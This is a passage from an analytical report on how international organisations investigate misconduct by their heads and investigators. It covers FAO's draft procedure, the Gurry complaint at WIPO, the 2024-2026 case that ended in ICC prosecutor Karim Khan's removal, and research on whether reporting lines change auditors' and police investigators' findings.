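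She also recommended that if the Secretary-General does not appoint an executive head, the head's contract should say that the staff regulations and misconduct policies apply. The head would then have the same duties and rights as other staff, and could no longer argue that staff rules do not bind elected officials. In Recommendation 7, she asked the governing bodies to adopt formal procedures by the end of 2021.

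### FAO's attempt to write a procedure

FAO's member states first discussed Recommendation 7 in November 2021, a few weeks before the deadline, and were still amending a draft four years later. Two committees of member states, one legal and one financial, did most of the work. The papers show in unusual detail what governments disagree about when deciding who may investigate a director-general.

The main disagreement was over what part governments should play in establishing the facts. FAO's *Recommendation 7 of the JIU Report* (2024) records that the legal committee regarded fact-finding as "an impartial technical exercise", but thought the governing bodies' role during it still had to be determined. The committee also wanted to avoid creating new bodies or amending FAO's basic legal texts where possible. It rejected a standing special committee, and suggested considering OIOS as the only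 investigator instead of a list of several firms and agencies.

By February 2025 the members had dropped more options, according to FAO's *Recommendation 7 of the JIU Report* (2025). One would have given a role to the chairs and vice-chairs of the regional groups, in which governments coordinate their positions. Another would have let member states reject a finding by the Inspector General and the oversight committee's chair that a complaint deserved further review. The members also dropped a proposed veto over the outside investigator's decision to open an investigation.

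Member states kept more control over what happens after the investigation. After two of them commented in writing, the secretariat deleted the option of letting the outside investigator decide whether the case should proceed to a decision on sanctions. Many states also wanted the Conference, in which every member has a seat, to keep the final decision rather than delegate it to the smaller Council. It is sensible to have investigators interview witnesses and leave sanctions on an elected official to diplomats, but the process could be slow, since the Conference normally meets only every two years.

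Under the version that the legal committee attached to its October 2025 report, FAO's *Informe del 123.º período de sesiones* (2025), anyone can complain to the Inspector General, whether or not they have a connection with FAO. Within eight working days of receiving a complaint, the Inspector General makes an initial determination and sends it to the chair of the oversight committee, which must approve it. If the Inspector General and the committee both think the complaint does not merit further review, the case ends, and the committee counts it in the statistics in its annual report.

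If the complaint is not dismissed, it goes to the Independent Chairperson of the Council, who presides over the Council without representing a country. The Chairperson has five working days to choose an outside investigator from a list and send them the file. The Inspector General's office compiles the list, and the investigators on it have a standing agreement with FAO. The investigator then has 30 working days, or 45 with an extension, to decide whether there are grounds for a full investigation, and that decision is final.

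The investigator's report goes to a special committee made up of the Finance Committee's chair and members. The special committee decides whether to close the case or start the decision-making phase, which ends in the Conference.

Under the draft, the Inspector General cannot close a complaint alone, which removes the most obvious weakness of other agencies' rules. But the Chairperson must notify the Director-General, and include a copy of the complaint, within the same five days in which the file goes to the investigator. The Director-General could therefore know about the allegation for up to nine weeks before a full investigation opens, while still running the organisation where the witnesses work. The chair of the oversight committee can withhold parts of the complaint to protect the investigation, but knowing that a complaint exists may be enough to guess who made it.

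Interim measures, such as requiring the accused to go on leave, could reduce this risk. Under the draft, the Council decides on these measures after a recommendation from the special committee, which would probably leave the accused time to delete messages or speak to witnesses. Letting the Chairperson delay the notice until the investigator had secured the records would address the problem more directly.

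The members also tried to protect the Director-General from politically motivated complaints. The draft prohibits complaints intended to interfere with the Director-General's legitimate authority, and treats a staff member's complaint as misconduct if there is proof of bad faith. Acts of legitimate and reasonable management of FAO do not count as misconduct. That exclusion could cause arguments in abuse of authority cases. For example, a Director-General who moves a critic to a distant office could defend the transfer as management, and the investigator would have to decide whether it was reasonable.

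By October 2025, FAO's members had agreed on much of a procedure for investigating the Director-General, but they had not adopted it. They had agreed that technical experts would investigate and member states would decide. The secretariat proposed issuing the procedure as a resolution of the Conference, whose next regular session is in 2027. FAO would then also have to change the Inspector General's charter, the oversight committee's terms of reference and the Director-General's contract.

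### The complaint against Francis Gurry at WIPO

WIPO received a complaint against its Director-General, Francis Gurry, before most agencies had thought about rules for such cases. In April 2014 James Pooley, one of Gurry's deputies, reported him for misconduct. Pooley alleged that Gurry had been involved in secretly taking DNA samples from staff in 2008 to find out who had written anonymous letters attacking him. He also alleged that Gurry had intervened in a tender so that the contract went to a company run by an acquaintance. Gurry denied wrongdoing. A few weeks after the complaint, the member states confirmed him for a second six-year term.

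OIOS investigated the allegations in 2015, so the investigators were not Gurry's subordinates. Their report, completed in February 2016, went to the chair of WIPO's General Assembly. OIOS found no evidence that Gurry had been involved in taking the samples. It concluded that his conduct on the tender might be inconsistent with the standards expected of WIPO staff, and recommended that the chair consider appropriate action.

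The outside investigation therefore worked reasonably well, but WIPO had no settled process for handling the report. The chair had it, but most member states did not, and some governments had to press for access. They later received a redacted version. In October 2016, two and a half years after the complaint, the member states closed the matter without disciplinary action, and Gurry served out his term. Their decision is hard to assess because they had no agreed criteria for judging conduct that an investigator had described as possibly below standard. States could vote to close the matter because they wanted to keep Gurry or because they thought the tender unimportant.

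WIPO then revised its rules. Under the charter of October 2018, the head of oversight or an outside investigator assessed a complaint against the Director-General, on the oversight committee's advice. The chairs of the General Assembly and the Coordination Committee, a smaller body of member states, decided whether to open a case, and an outside body investigated. The report, which a single chair could previously have been the only person to receive, went to both chairs, with copies to the oversight committee, the external auditor and the head of oversight.

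As Roscher pointed out in 2020, the new rules still did not explain how the member states should reach a conclusion. The list of people who received the report also left out the other member states. The more recent rules in FAO's comparison fill part of this gap by letting the Coordination Committee order interim measures and start the decision-making phase, and by giving the Assembly the final decision. But FAO lists both the oversight division and an outside body as possible investigators. This would be a step back from the 2018 rule if it means that WIPO's own staff could investigate the Director-General.

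### Complaints against the investigators

Investigators can also commit misconduct, and people under investigation have a reason to accuse them of it. An oversight office should not investigate its own head. But if the executive head handles allegations against the head of oversight, an executive head under investigation could respond by opening a case against the person investigating him.

Roscher found detailed procedures for investigating the head at six organisations: UNDP, UNHCR, FAO, the ILO, UNESCO and WIPO. IAEA, ITU and WMO had none, which she thought probably reflected how little independence their oversight heads had. In Recommendation 8, she asked governing bodies to require formal procedures everywhere by the end of 2021.

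Even some of the detailed procedures gave the executive head most of the power. At the ILO, the Director-General had to inform the chairs of the governing body and the oversight committee of a complaint against the head of oversight, but he decided whether to open a case. He also decided on complaints against oversight staff. At WFP, the Executive Director chose an outside body to handle the complaint and received its report. UNICEF had no formal procedure, but told Roscher that its Executive Director received such complaints, chose the investigator and received the report. An executive head who could not lawfully dismiss an oversight head might still make the job very difficult with a long inquiry.

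UNDP kept its Administrator out of the handling of a complaint against its head of oversight. The chair of the audit committee assessed the complaint, decided whether to open a case and asked another organisation's oversight office to investigate. The report went to the chair and then to the legal office. The committee was not fully independent, but it was a better choice than the Administrator.

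WIPO's rules were probably the strongest. The Director-General received the complaint, but the oversight committee arranged the preliminary evaluation and recommended an investigator. The Director-General and the chair of the Coordination Committee then decided jointly whether to open a case. The oversight committee, the external auditors and the chairs of the member state bodies all received copies of the report. A Director-General who wanted to retaliate would have had to persuade several people he did not employ.

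Complaints against ordinary investigators are less at risk from interference by the executive head and more at risk from loyalty within the office. UNDP and FAO let the head of oversight decide whether to open a case but required outsiders to investigate it. At IMO, the investigation could be given to directors whose departments the same investigators might have to examine.

The UN Secretariat has one of the larger gaps in its rules for complaints against investigators. The head of OIOS may refer complaints about its staff to an external investigator, but does not have to. No formal procedure covers complaints against the head of OIOS. The Secretary-General would decide whether to investigate, choose the investigators and receive the report. These gaps matter more as other agencies hand OIOS their most sensitive cases. A head of WMO or ICAO who believed an OIOS investigator had mistreated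 them would have to complain to that investigator's superior.

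## The investigation of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2024 to 2026

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its 125 member states elect the prosecutor, who runs a separate office and has much the same power over its staff as an executive head. On 24 July 2026 the states removed Karim Khan, a British barrister who had been prosecutor since 2021. A junior lawyer in his office had accused him of sexual misconduct, and he also faced allegations of retaliating against colleagues who reported it. Khan denies all wrongdoing and says there was no sexual relationship of any kind.

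The case tested an arrangement that several UN agencies have adopted for their own heads, in which OIOS investigates and member states decide. The ICC had never removed a prosecutor before, and the states wrote many of the rules while the case was under way. The OIOS report, the legal advice on it and the reasons for the final recommendation are confidential, so the public knows them mainly from journalists who saw leaked copies.

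### The Independent Oversight Mechanism and the first inquiry

The court has an oversight office, the Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM), which conducts investigations, evaluations and inspections. The Assembly of States Parties, the governing body made up of all member states, created it under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. According to the Assembly's October 2024 press release, *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct*, the IOM reports directly to the Assembly and has full operational independence from the court. Its mandate covers elected officials, so it could investigate the prosecutor without reporting to him.

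On 3 May 2024 the IOM received a third-party complaint about Khan. Two of the alleged victim's co-workers had made it, the Associated Press reported, and the IOM closed the inquiry after five days because she decided against a formal complaint, saying she feared retaliation. The IOM asks for an alleged victim's consent before it investigates. She would neither confirm nor deny what her colleagues had reported, according to the *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026) by the human rights federation FIDH and five other organisations.

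The consent rule rightly lets victims of harassment refuse an investigation that would expose them to questions, gossip and possible revenge. But if the accused runs the office, a victim may refuse out of fear of him, and the case then ends. The IOM did not answer to Khan, but the complainant did. She later told CNN that he "was not just my boss, he was everyone's boss", according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over allegations of sexual misconduct* (2026).

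The IOM could perhaps have questioned the two colleagues and secured messages and travel records without a statement from her. But that would have gone against her wishes, and in a small office Khan might soon have guessed who the inquiry was about.

Official accounts of the closure differ slightly. FIDH quotes the IOM as deciding that "no investigation was necessary at this stage", while the Assembly's president, Päivi Kaukoranta of Finland, said that the IOM was "not in a position to proceed". The first wording would mean that the IOM had judged the complaint, and the second only that it lacked a willing witness. Kaukoranta added that the IOM had recommended measures to safeguard everyone's rights, but did not say what they were. The IOM's account of the closure is in the Assembly of States Parties' *Annual report of the Head of the Independent Oversight Mechanism* (2024), dated 18 October,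 more than five months after the complaint.

### Why the case went to OIOS

The allegations became public on 24 October 2024. Four days later Khan asked the head of the IOM to open an immediate investigation into them and the surrounding circumstances. On 6 November the IOM explained to the Assembly's bureau, an executive committee of 21 members, why it had closed the case. It said it would not object to an external investigation if the woman wanted one. The bureau agreed that Kaukoranta should look for an outside investigator, and on 11 November she announced she was seeking one.

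In her statement, published by the Assembly of States Parties, Kaukoranta acknowledged that the IOM was competent to investigate. She justified the exception by citing the IOM's victim-centred approach and "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest", but did not explain the conflicts. She may have meant that the IOM would have had to reopen a case it had already closed, and that people would have questioned its motives whatever it found.

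OIOS began work that month, although the Assembly did not name it publicly until May 2025. Khan had no authority over OIOS's staff or budget. According to press reports cited by FIDH, its mandate covered both the alleged sexual misconduct and retaliation. Kaukoranta promised that the investigation would respect the legal framework of the court and the IOM, but the Assembly has never published the terms of reference. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the Assembly asked OIOS to say which witnesses it believed, a question that later caused serious trouble.

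Cyril Laucci, a defence lawyer at the court, objected to the decision to bypass the IOM. He argued that the rules in force in 2024 required the IOM to investigate, that it "did not function in this case", and that the Assembly had to improvise (Laucci, 2026). FIDH notes that rule 26 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence allows either the IOM or an external investigator, but it cites the version that the Assembly amended in December 2025.

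Judged only on independence, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) was a defensible choice. The prosecutor had little basis for complaining that the court's Independent Oversight Mechanism had been too hostile to him, since it had closed the first inquiry. The drawback of the change was that OIOS and the court had no established procedure for handling the OIOS report.

### Six months without a suspension

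Khan remained in charge of his office for about six months after the external investigation began. On 16 May 2025 he announced that he would go on leave until the investigation ended, and his two deputies took over, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *ICC Deputy Prosecutors*. The leave was voluntary, and the bureau did not suspend him until June 2026, under a rule that the Assembly had amended in the meantime.

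Witnesses thus worked for Khan during the first half of the investigation, although they might give evidence about him. According to the Associated Press, the OIOS report records accusations that, before his leave, his behaviour towards two staff members who had supported the woman was "retaliatory in nature". The ABILA ICC Committee (2026), a group of international lawyers in the United States, also cited allegations of retaliation from this period in an April 2026 statement, which one of its members did not endorse. Khan denies these allegations too.

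Suspending a prosecutor as soon as someone accuses him would make it easy for governments to disrupt the court's work with a complaint. The risk was unusually high in Khan's case because he had applied for arrest warrants against Israeli leaders. A middle course would have been to transfer authority over the complainant and the known witnesses to someone else, such as a deputy, who could have decided on their contracts and assignments while Khan continued with the criminal cases.

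### Who heard the witnesses

On 4 June 2025 the bureau agreed to set up a panel of three judges from outside the court. On 24 June the Assembly of States Parties confirmed that the OIOS report would go to the panel on receipt. In July the bureau specified that the panel would be advisory and would assess the legal character of the facts, while OIOS would establish them.

The Assembly of States Parties had already been discussing such panels, following an independent expert review of the court. During these talks, the court's elected officials proposed that panels supervise investigations. A November 2024 Assembly report records concerns that this could undermine the IOM's independence. People whom the IOM might investigate would have had a say in designing a body above it. States chose a narrower model, in which a panel advises only after the investigation is complete.

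The process now had four stages:

| Body | Its task | What it worked from |
|---|---|---|
| OIOS | Establish the facts | Interviews with witnesses, and documents |
| Panel of three judges | Advise whether the facts amounted to misconduct | The OIOS report, more than 5,000 pages of evidence and Khan's submissions |
| Bureau (21 members) | Decide whether misconduct had occurred and how serious it was | The same evidence, the judges' advice, and submissions from Khan and the complainant |
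| Assembly (125 states) | Vote on removal | All of this, and the bureau's decision |

OIOS was apparently the only body that questioned witnesses in person. The later decision-makers read what witnesses had told OIOS, so they depended on its investigators to report which witnesses had seemed truthful and why.

On 5 December 2025 the Assembly amended the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence and its own rules of procedure to cover the disciplinary process. The OIOS report reached the presidency six days later, so the Assembly could not have tailored the amendments to the report's conclusions. But everyone voting knew that the new rules would apply first to the prosecutor's case.

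### The OIOS report and the judges' advice

OIOS found evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" in Khan's office, at his home and on official travel, according to the Associated Press, which saw a copy of the report. OIOS recommended that the court consider appropriate action. Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, said that OIOS had made 137 findings and that none concluded that Khan had committed misconduct (Alacaci, 2026, *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan*). OIOS had no mandate to decide on misconduct, so the lack of such a conclusion helps Khan less than it might seem.

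In a UN Secretariat case, a senior manager would have decided next whether the facts were proven, but nobody clearly had this task in the Khan case. OIOS had collected evidence and made findings, which the judges were supposed to take as established. But the judges found that OIOS had "failed to indicate which witnesses' testimony they found credible" and had not resolved inconsistencies between accounts.

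The judges delivered their 85-page advice on 9 March 2026. They wrote that the findings did not establish misconduct or breach of duty under the relevant legal framework, and that a proper assessment would require resolving several outstanding disputes. According to press reports cited by FIDH, they said they could not determine definitively whether the alleged misconduct had occurred.

The judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears appeals from ICC staff. OIOS usually investigates for organisations with a lower standard, so the Khan case was a harder test of whether its reports would be adequate in another legal system. The difference in standards may not have been the main problem, though, because a decision-maker choosing between two conflicting accounts needs some assessment of the witnesses under either standard.

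Accounts differ on why the judges used the higher standard of proof. The Associated Press, citing the panel's advice, reported that they were to use it. FIDH argues that they perhaps should not have applied any standard, because weighing proof is part of fact-finding, which was outside their mandate. It also doubts that the ILO tribunal's case law covers elected officials, and notes that the tribunal has said the standard should not be an "insuperable barrier" to discipline.

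FIDH's argument is consistent with the panel's mandate. But if OIOS had not settled which version of events was true, the judges could not have described the legal character of the facts without choosing a version themselves. Treating the complainant's account as established would have decided the case against Khan without anyone having weighed the evidence. The panel would probably have done better to send the report back to OIOS with questions about particular witnesses. FIDH found no reports that the panel tried to do this, and it is unclear whether the panel's mandate would have allowed it.

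Khan's supporters took the advice as clearing him. His lawyers stressed that the panel had unanimously found that misconduct was not established. In an ordinary staff case, an unproven charge does fail. FIDH replied that the panel had described obstacles to completing its task and that its legal advice could not exonerate anyone. On 23 March Kaukoranta asked people not to draw conclusions from press reports, since nobody had yet decided anything.

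### The bureau's finding of serious misconduct

The bureau reportedly voted on 1 April 2026 to continue the proceedings. In an article that month, Laucci argued that the procedure provided for no further steps once the panel had found no basis for discipline. He accepted that the panel's advice was not binding, but thought the bureau could depart from it only in Khan's favour. FIDH cites rule 82 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, under which the bureau can recommend removal if it finds serious misconduct and disagrees with the panel. The rule seems to cover this situation, so Laucci's argument is hard to reconcile with its text.

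To disagree with the judges, the bureau still had to settle the facts itself. In May it reportedly received written submissions from Khan and the complainant. On 8 June it decided by a qualified majority to refer the case to the Assembly and suspend Khan immediately, on full pay. It had found "serious misconduct" and a "serious breach of duty", according to *A sexual misconduct probe against ICC's chief prosecutor* (2026), an Associated Press report based on documents and carried by ABC News. Khan's lawyers called the decision "unlawful, procedurally unfair and unsupported by evidence".

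The bureau did not publish its reasons. Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation* says Reuters saw documents in which the bureau concluded that Khan had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with the junior lawyer. A less reliable source, Cameroon Concord News' *International Criminal Court removes Karim Khan as chief prosecutor*, quotes the bureau as finding the relationship proven "beyond reasonable doubt" and reasoning that such a relationship could never be appropriate because of the difference in power. The Associated Press also reported a finding that Khan had tried to stop the woman from pursuing her allegations.

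If these accounts are accurate, the bureau used the judges' standard of proof on largely the same evidence and reached the opposite result. It may have done so by relying on a narrower fact. A sexual relationship with a subordinate could be misconduct whether or not she consented, so the bureau would not have needed to settle the hardest dispute between the two accounts. This is a reasonable way to decide a workplace case, because the employer only needs to know whether a manager breached his duties.

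It also produced a finding that matched neither side's account. The complainant said that the contact was non-consensual, and Khan said that there had been no sexual relationship. His lawyers had a fair point about the process, because a committee of diplomats used the written record to resolve a dispute that three judges had considered unresolved on that record. Senior UN officials also decide disciplinary cases from the written record, but UN staff can then appeal to a tribunal, and it was uncertain whether Khan could.

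### The vote of 24 July 2026

The Assembly met at UN headquarters in New York, where all 125 member states have missions. An automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026), shows that the states agreed to discuss the case in private. Observers and non-governmental organisations had to leave the room. The Assembly also let several states vote that had fallen behind on their contributions. Only seven still needed this permission, so the majority for removal would have been large enough without their votes.

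A motion from Sierra Leone that would have made removal harder failed early in the session, diplomats told the Associated Press (Quell, Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations*). In the secret ballot, 82 states voted to remove Khan. AFP's sources said 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The remaining 15 did not vote.

Removing a prosecutor requires an absolute majority, or 63 of the 125 member states. TheNigeriaLawyer (2026) reported in June that there would be two votes, the first needing two thirds of the 125 states to uphold the finding of misconduct. Khan's lawyers say the Assembly replaced the two votes with a single motion during the case. Two thirds of 125 is 84, so the 82 votes in favour would have fallen two short. If the two-thirds rule counted only states that voted for or against, 82 out of 95 would have been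 more than enough. FIDH's guide, written before the session, mentions only the vote by absolute majority.

The change probably had less effect on the vote count than on what delegates could express. Under the rules that FIDH describes, a vote against removal would have sent the case back to the bureau to choose a lesser penalty, so a state that believed the misconduct unproven could not vote to end the case. Yet Kaukoranta announced afterwards that the Assembly itself had decided that Khan "committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty", according to the United Nations' transcript of the closing session, *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. Two separate votes would have shown how many states accepted the finding and how many accepted the penalty.

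Khan's lawyers also said that the Assembly barred him and them from addressing it, and that he "was never given a fair opportunity to be heard". Kaukoranta said that the process had fully respected his rights, and listed the documents the states had considered, including his written submissions to the judges and the bureau. He therefore had a chance to answer in writing. An oral hearing, preferably before the bureau made its finding, would have taken more time, but it would have been valuable because the case depended so heavily on credibility.

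### The complainant and the prosecutor's staff

Almost 27 months passed between the first complaint and the vote, during which the complainant also went on leave from the court. "I have been left with little dignity and no privacy," she told the Associated Press. According to press reports cited by FIDH, private intelligence firms in London spent months collecting personal information about her, her family and officials including Kaukoranta. Dutch police are investigating possible offences. Newspapers also published leaked parts of a report that neither the complainant nor Khan could openly discuss, which harmed both of them.

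Kaukoranta's list of documents includes submissions by Khan to the judges and the bureau, but submissions by the complainant only to the bureau. If the list is complete, the judges heard directly only from Khan when they considered an investigation that had not resolved the conflict between the two accounts.

On 1 April 2026, after news of the judges' advice, staff in the prosecutor's office wrote to the Assembly that they were seriously concerned about Khan's possible return. One senior staff member told the Associated Press that "people are deeply afraid" of retaliation. Their fear shows the harm a long process does when the accused may return to manage the witnesses, though it does not show that the allegations were true.

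FIDH also says the complainant may be entitled to her own decision on whether she suffered harassment, and to a remedy, neither of which a vote on the prosecutor could provide. The ILO's tribunal treats a harassment complaint and a disciplinary case as separate, and it has faulted organisations that examined a harassment complaint only as a disciplinary matter. In June 2026, FIDH found no public sign that the court had assigned anyone to decide the harassment complaint. An employer that fails to prove misconduct by its standard for dismissal could still owe a complainant protection or compensation.

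### Sanctions and political pressure

On 20 May 2024, seventeen days after the IOM received the first complaint, Khan applied for warrants against Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his defence minister and leaders of Hamas. The United States later imposed sanctions on Khan and other court officials, some of whom lost bank accounts and US visas. In the month of the vote, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court.

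Khan's lawyers have said that he was the target of an orchestrated campaign because of the warrants. The IADL (2026), an international association of lawyers that opposed his removal, drew attention to the timing of the allegations. Israeli officials accused Khan of seeking the warrants to distract from the complaint. The order of events in May 2024 is consistent with either accusation but does not prove one. FIDH says there is no publicly available evidence that the staff who reported Khan were part of a plot. According to Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026), the complainant said she had hesitated to come forward because it might affect the court's work.

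Political pressure could have swayed the vote either way. Some governments may have wanted to remove a prosecutor whom Washington opposed, and others may have wanted to keep him to avoid appearing to give in. The secret ballot protected smaller states from punishment for their vote, but it also made their motives impossible to check. Iva Vukusic, a researcher at Utrecht University, told the Associated Press that political considerations "have been folded into this". More than 180 Palestinian and other rights groups called the process a political referendum, according to Cameroon Concord News.

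Removing Khan was a poor way to stop the cases against Israeli leaders, because only the court's judges can withdraw the warrants and his deputies continued the investigations. In Swissinfo's *Dismissal of ICC prosecutor further weakens the court*, Marc Finaud of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that proceedings that could damage the court's reputation should rest strictly on legal grounds. The Assembly could have shown more easily that its proceedings against Khan rested on legal grounds if the rules had been adopted before anyone knew who the accused would be. After the vote, Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court prosecutor removed* (2026) called on governments to protect the court's independence and on the court to ensure a safe workplace.

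### Whether Khan can appeal

Khan's lawyers promised to challenge the removal through every available legal route, but it is unclear whether any exists. The Rome Statute provides no appeal against a prosecutor's removal. The staff rules that give access to the ILO's tribunal apply only to staff, and the prosecutor is an elected official. The tribunal has accepted cases from ICC judges about their terms of appointment, but it has left open whether an official could challenge a removal.

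In March 2023, the IOM told a working group of member states that they should consider what would happen if the tribunal overruled the Assembly. The rules still do not clearly address this. Prospect, which thought a legal challenge unlikely to succeed, reported that Khan's team was still talking about one after the vote.

If the tribunal did accept a case, it would probably have to examine the weakest point in the process, which is how the bureau found the facts proven after the judges had said they were not. The court may have a new prosecutor by then, since Khan's removal started the election of a successor, whom the states are not expected to choose before 2027. Even a successful appeal might therefore bring him compensation but not return him to his job.

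## What studies show about the effect of reporting lines

Most arguments for moving investigators away from management rest on reasoning about incentives or on single cases, such as the investigation of Karim Khan. A proper test would randomly assign reporting lines to similar organisations and compare what their investigators found. Organisations have little reason to agree to this, and they rarely share their case files. Researchers have instead asked auditors to judge invented cases, compared police departments that handle complaints in different ways, counted hotline reports and sent companies test complaints. Each method addresses a slightly different question from who should supervise an organisation's investigators.

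### Experiments with internal auditors

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud and reported either to the board's audit committee or to management. Those who reported to the committee gave lower ratings of fraud risk. They also felt more personally threatened by the prospect of telling the committee about a high risk than by telling management. These results contradict the usual assumption that internal auditors deliver bad news more freely to the committee.

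This is the opposite of what the reporting line should achieve. One possible reason is that an auditor who warns the committee is criticising managers he works with every day in front of the people who supervise them. Telling the managers privately gives them time to fix the problem first. The committee might also ask why he did not notice it earlier.

The experiment concerned risk ratings, which are predictions, and no one was accused of anything. An investigator who has found forged invoices has less room to adjust the conclusion. But investigators make similar judgments in the preliminary assessment of a complaint with little evidence, and the same fear could affect them there.

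Later experiments have not settled the question. Boyle (2012), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship*, also studied practising internal auditors. They rated control risk, the risk that a company's checks fail, higher when their chief reported mainly to the chair of the audit committee. They also rated fraud risk, which Norman and colleagues had studied, higher in that case, but the difference was only marginally significant.

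Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, asked internal auditors whether a flaw in a company's controls was a "material weakness", the most serious category. When the flaw was in a particular process, auditors were somewhat less likely to call it a material weakness if management, rather than the audit committee, had the main influence over their department. This weakly supports the usual assumption that auditors are more independent when they answer to the audit committee. Auditors were also less willing to apply the label to a poor "tone at the top", the example set by senior managers, than to a faulty process. They might also under-report a problem if the audit committee itself was the weakness.

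The last result suggests that when a governing body appoints and dismisses the head of investigations, investigators may hesitate over complaints that embarrass that body. Gramling and Schneider acknowledge that their participants were not risking their pay or jobs, so the experiment may have understated the pressure.

Career prospects may change the effect of a reporting line. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground, where future managers work for a few years before moving to another department. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. When internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to senior management rated the risks in line with management's wishes.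 Otherwise, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings. This fits the worry at UNHCR that investigators who must later work elsewhere in the agency cannot be independent.

But this experiment also had a surprising result, as the auditors recommended the investment more favourably when they reported to the audit committee. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) later compared trainee managers with career auditors in the United States and India. The two groups rated fraud and control risk similarly, and the combination of career type and reporting line made no significant difference either.

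The reporting line seems to have a more reliable effect on outsiders' opinions. James surveyed bank lending officers for *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* and found that they had less confidence in internal auditors who reported to senior management than in those who reported only to the audit committee. The officers were judging only the reporting structure. If auditors who reported to the audit committee responded as they did in the 2010 experiment, a company with that structure could gain its lenders' trust while receiving milder warnings about fraud.

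These experiments provide weak evidence that changing the reporting line alone would improve findings. Auditors seem to consider how the recipient of a report will react, and a committee can be as intimidating as a manager. None of the experiments had auditors investigate their own superior, where the reporting line should matter most.

### Police complaints in eight American cities

Police departments offer evidence from real cases because they receive many complaints from the public, record a decision on each allegation and differ in how far they let outsiders take part. Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*, analysed 5,563 investigated allegations from eight medium-sized to large cities, using two years of complaints from each city between 2004 and 2008. The departments sustained (found merit in) about 11 per cent of these allegations, but only about 2 per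 cent of those alleging improper force.

The cities used five models. The table gives the share of allegations sustained in the cities using each model, calculated from the city figures. The last column compares the odds that an allegation was sustained with the odds in departments that relied only on internal affairs, the unit that investigates officers, adjusted for the type of allegation.

| Who handled complaints | Cities | Share sustained | Odds of a sustained allegation |
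|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs only | Columbus, Fort Wayne | 11.8% | Basis for comparison |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 10.0% | No significant difference |
| The same, with citizens reviewing decisions or appeals | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 18.6% | 78% higher |
| Internal affairs or commanders, with an independent office receiving complaints | Portland | 2.2% | 80% lower |
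| Internal affairs for minor cases, an independent office for serious ones | Albuquerque | 16.5% | No significant difference |

A 78 per cent increase in the odds would raise a 10 per cent chance of a sustained allegation to only about 16.5 per cent. The citizen boards had this result without investigating anything themselves. Terrill and Ingram speculate that departments took more care because they knew outsiders would review their decisions.

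The effect of each model is hard to separate from other differences between the cities. Only Portland had an independent intake office, so its low rate of sustained allegations could be due to that office or to something else about the city. Commanders handled about four in five of the allegations there, and many decisions were still pending. The higher rate in the group with citizen review is due in large part to St. Petersburg, which sustained 29 per cent of allegations. Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg sustained 14 and 13 per cent, close to the rate in Columbus. They did better in the statistical comparison partly because they had more allegations of force, which departments seldom sustain.

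Terrill and Ingram also found that, after allowing for differences between the cities, the odds of a sustained allegation were 39 per cent lower when the officer's own commanders investigated than when internal affairs did. This is probably the study's most useful finding for other employers, because a UN department head who appoints a panel to investigate one of their own managers is in a position much like the commander's. Commanders may have been too close to their officers. As the researchers point out, they may also have understood the evidence better and cleared officers who deserved it. Departments also tended to send commanders the minor allegations, and the researchers could not fully allow for this.

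Allegations sent to an independent investigator were no more likely to succeed than those sent to internal affairs, but this comparison depends on one city, Albuquerque.

Earlier evidence pointed the other way. Terrill and Ingram cite Hickman's 2006 analysis of a national survey, in which departments with a civilian review board sustained 6 per cent of complaints about force and those without one sustained 11 per cent. The boards may have been ineffective, or people in those cities may have been more confident that someone would listen and so complained in cases that were harder to prove. A city may also create a board because residents already distrust its police.

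Another result shows that sustained allegations are a poor measure of fairness. The odds that an allegation was sustained were 43 per cent lower for Black complainants than for white ones, while Black officers had more allegations sustained against them than white officers did. Bias among investigators could explain both patterns, but so could differences between the cases, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

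### How a substantiation rate can fall while independence improves

Terrill and Ingram used the share of sustained allegations as a measure of effectiveness, but called it imprecise. International organisations usually call this the substantiation rate. It rises if investigators find more of the existing evidence, but it can also rise because more staff have misbehaved, because only people with strong evidence dare to complain, or because investigators have become too ready to believe accusers.

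Suppose an agency has 100 incidents of misconduct every year. At first the director-general can dismiss the head of investigations at will, and most staff think complaining is pointless. Then the member states take over appointing and removing the head. Staff begin to trust the unit, and the unit stops dropping awkward cases. All the figures in the table are invented, and each genuine complaint concerns a different incident.

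| | Before the reform | After the reform | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents of misconduct | 100 | 100 | No |
| Genuine complaints | 20 | 50 | No |
| Mistaken complaints | 20 | 100 | No |
| All complaints | 40 | 150 | Yes |
| Complaints the unit substantiates | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Substantiation rate | 25% | 20% | Yes |
| Share of all misconduct that the unit proves | 10% | 30% | No |

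The unit now proves three times as many cases and substantiates 60 per cent of genuine complaints, up from 50 per cent. But its published substantiation rate has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, because staff who are unsure of their facts have also started to come forward. A member state that judged the reform by that rate would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

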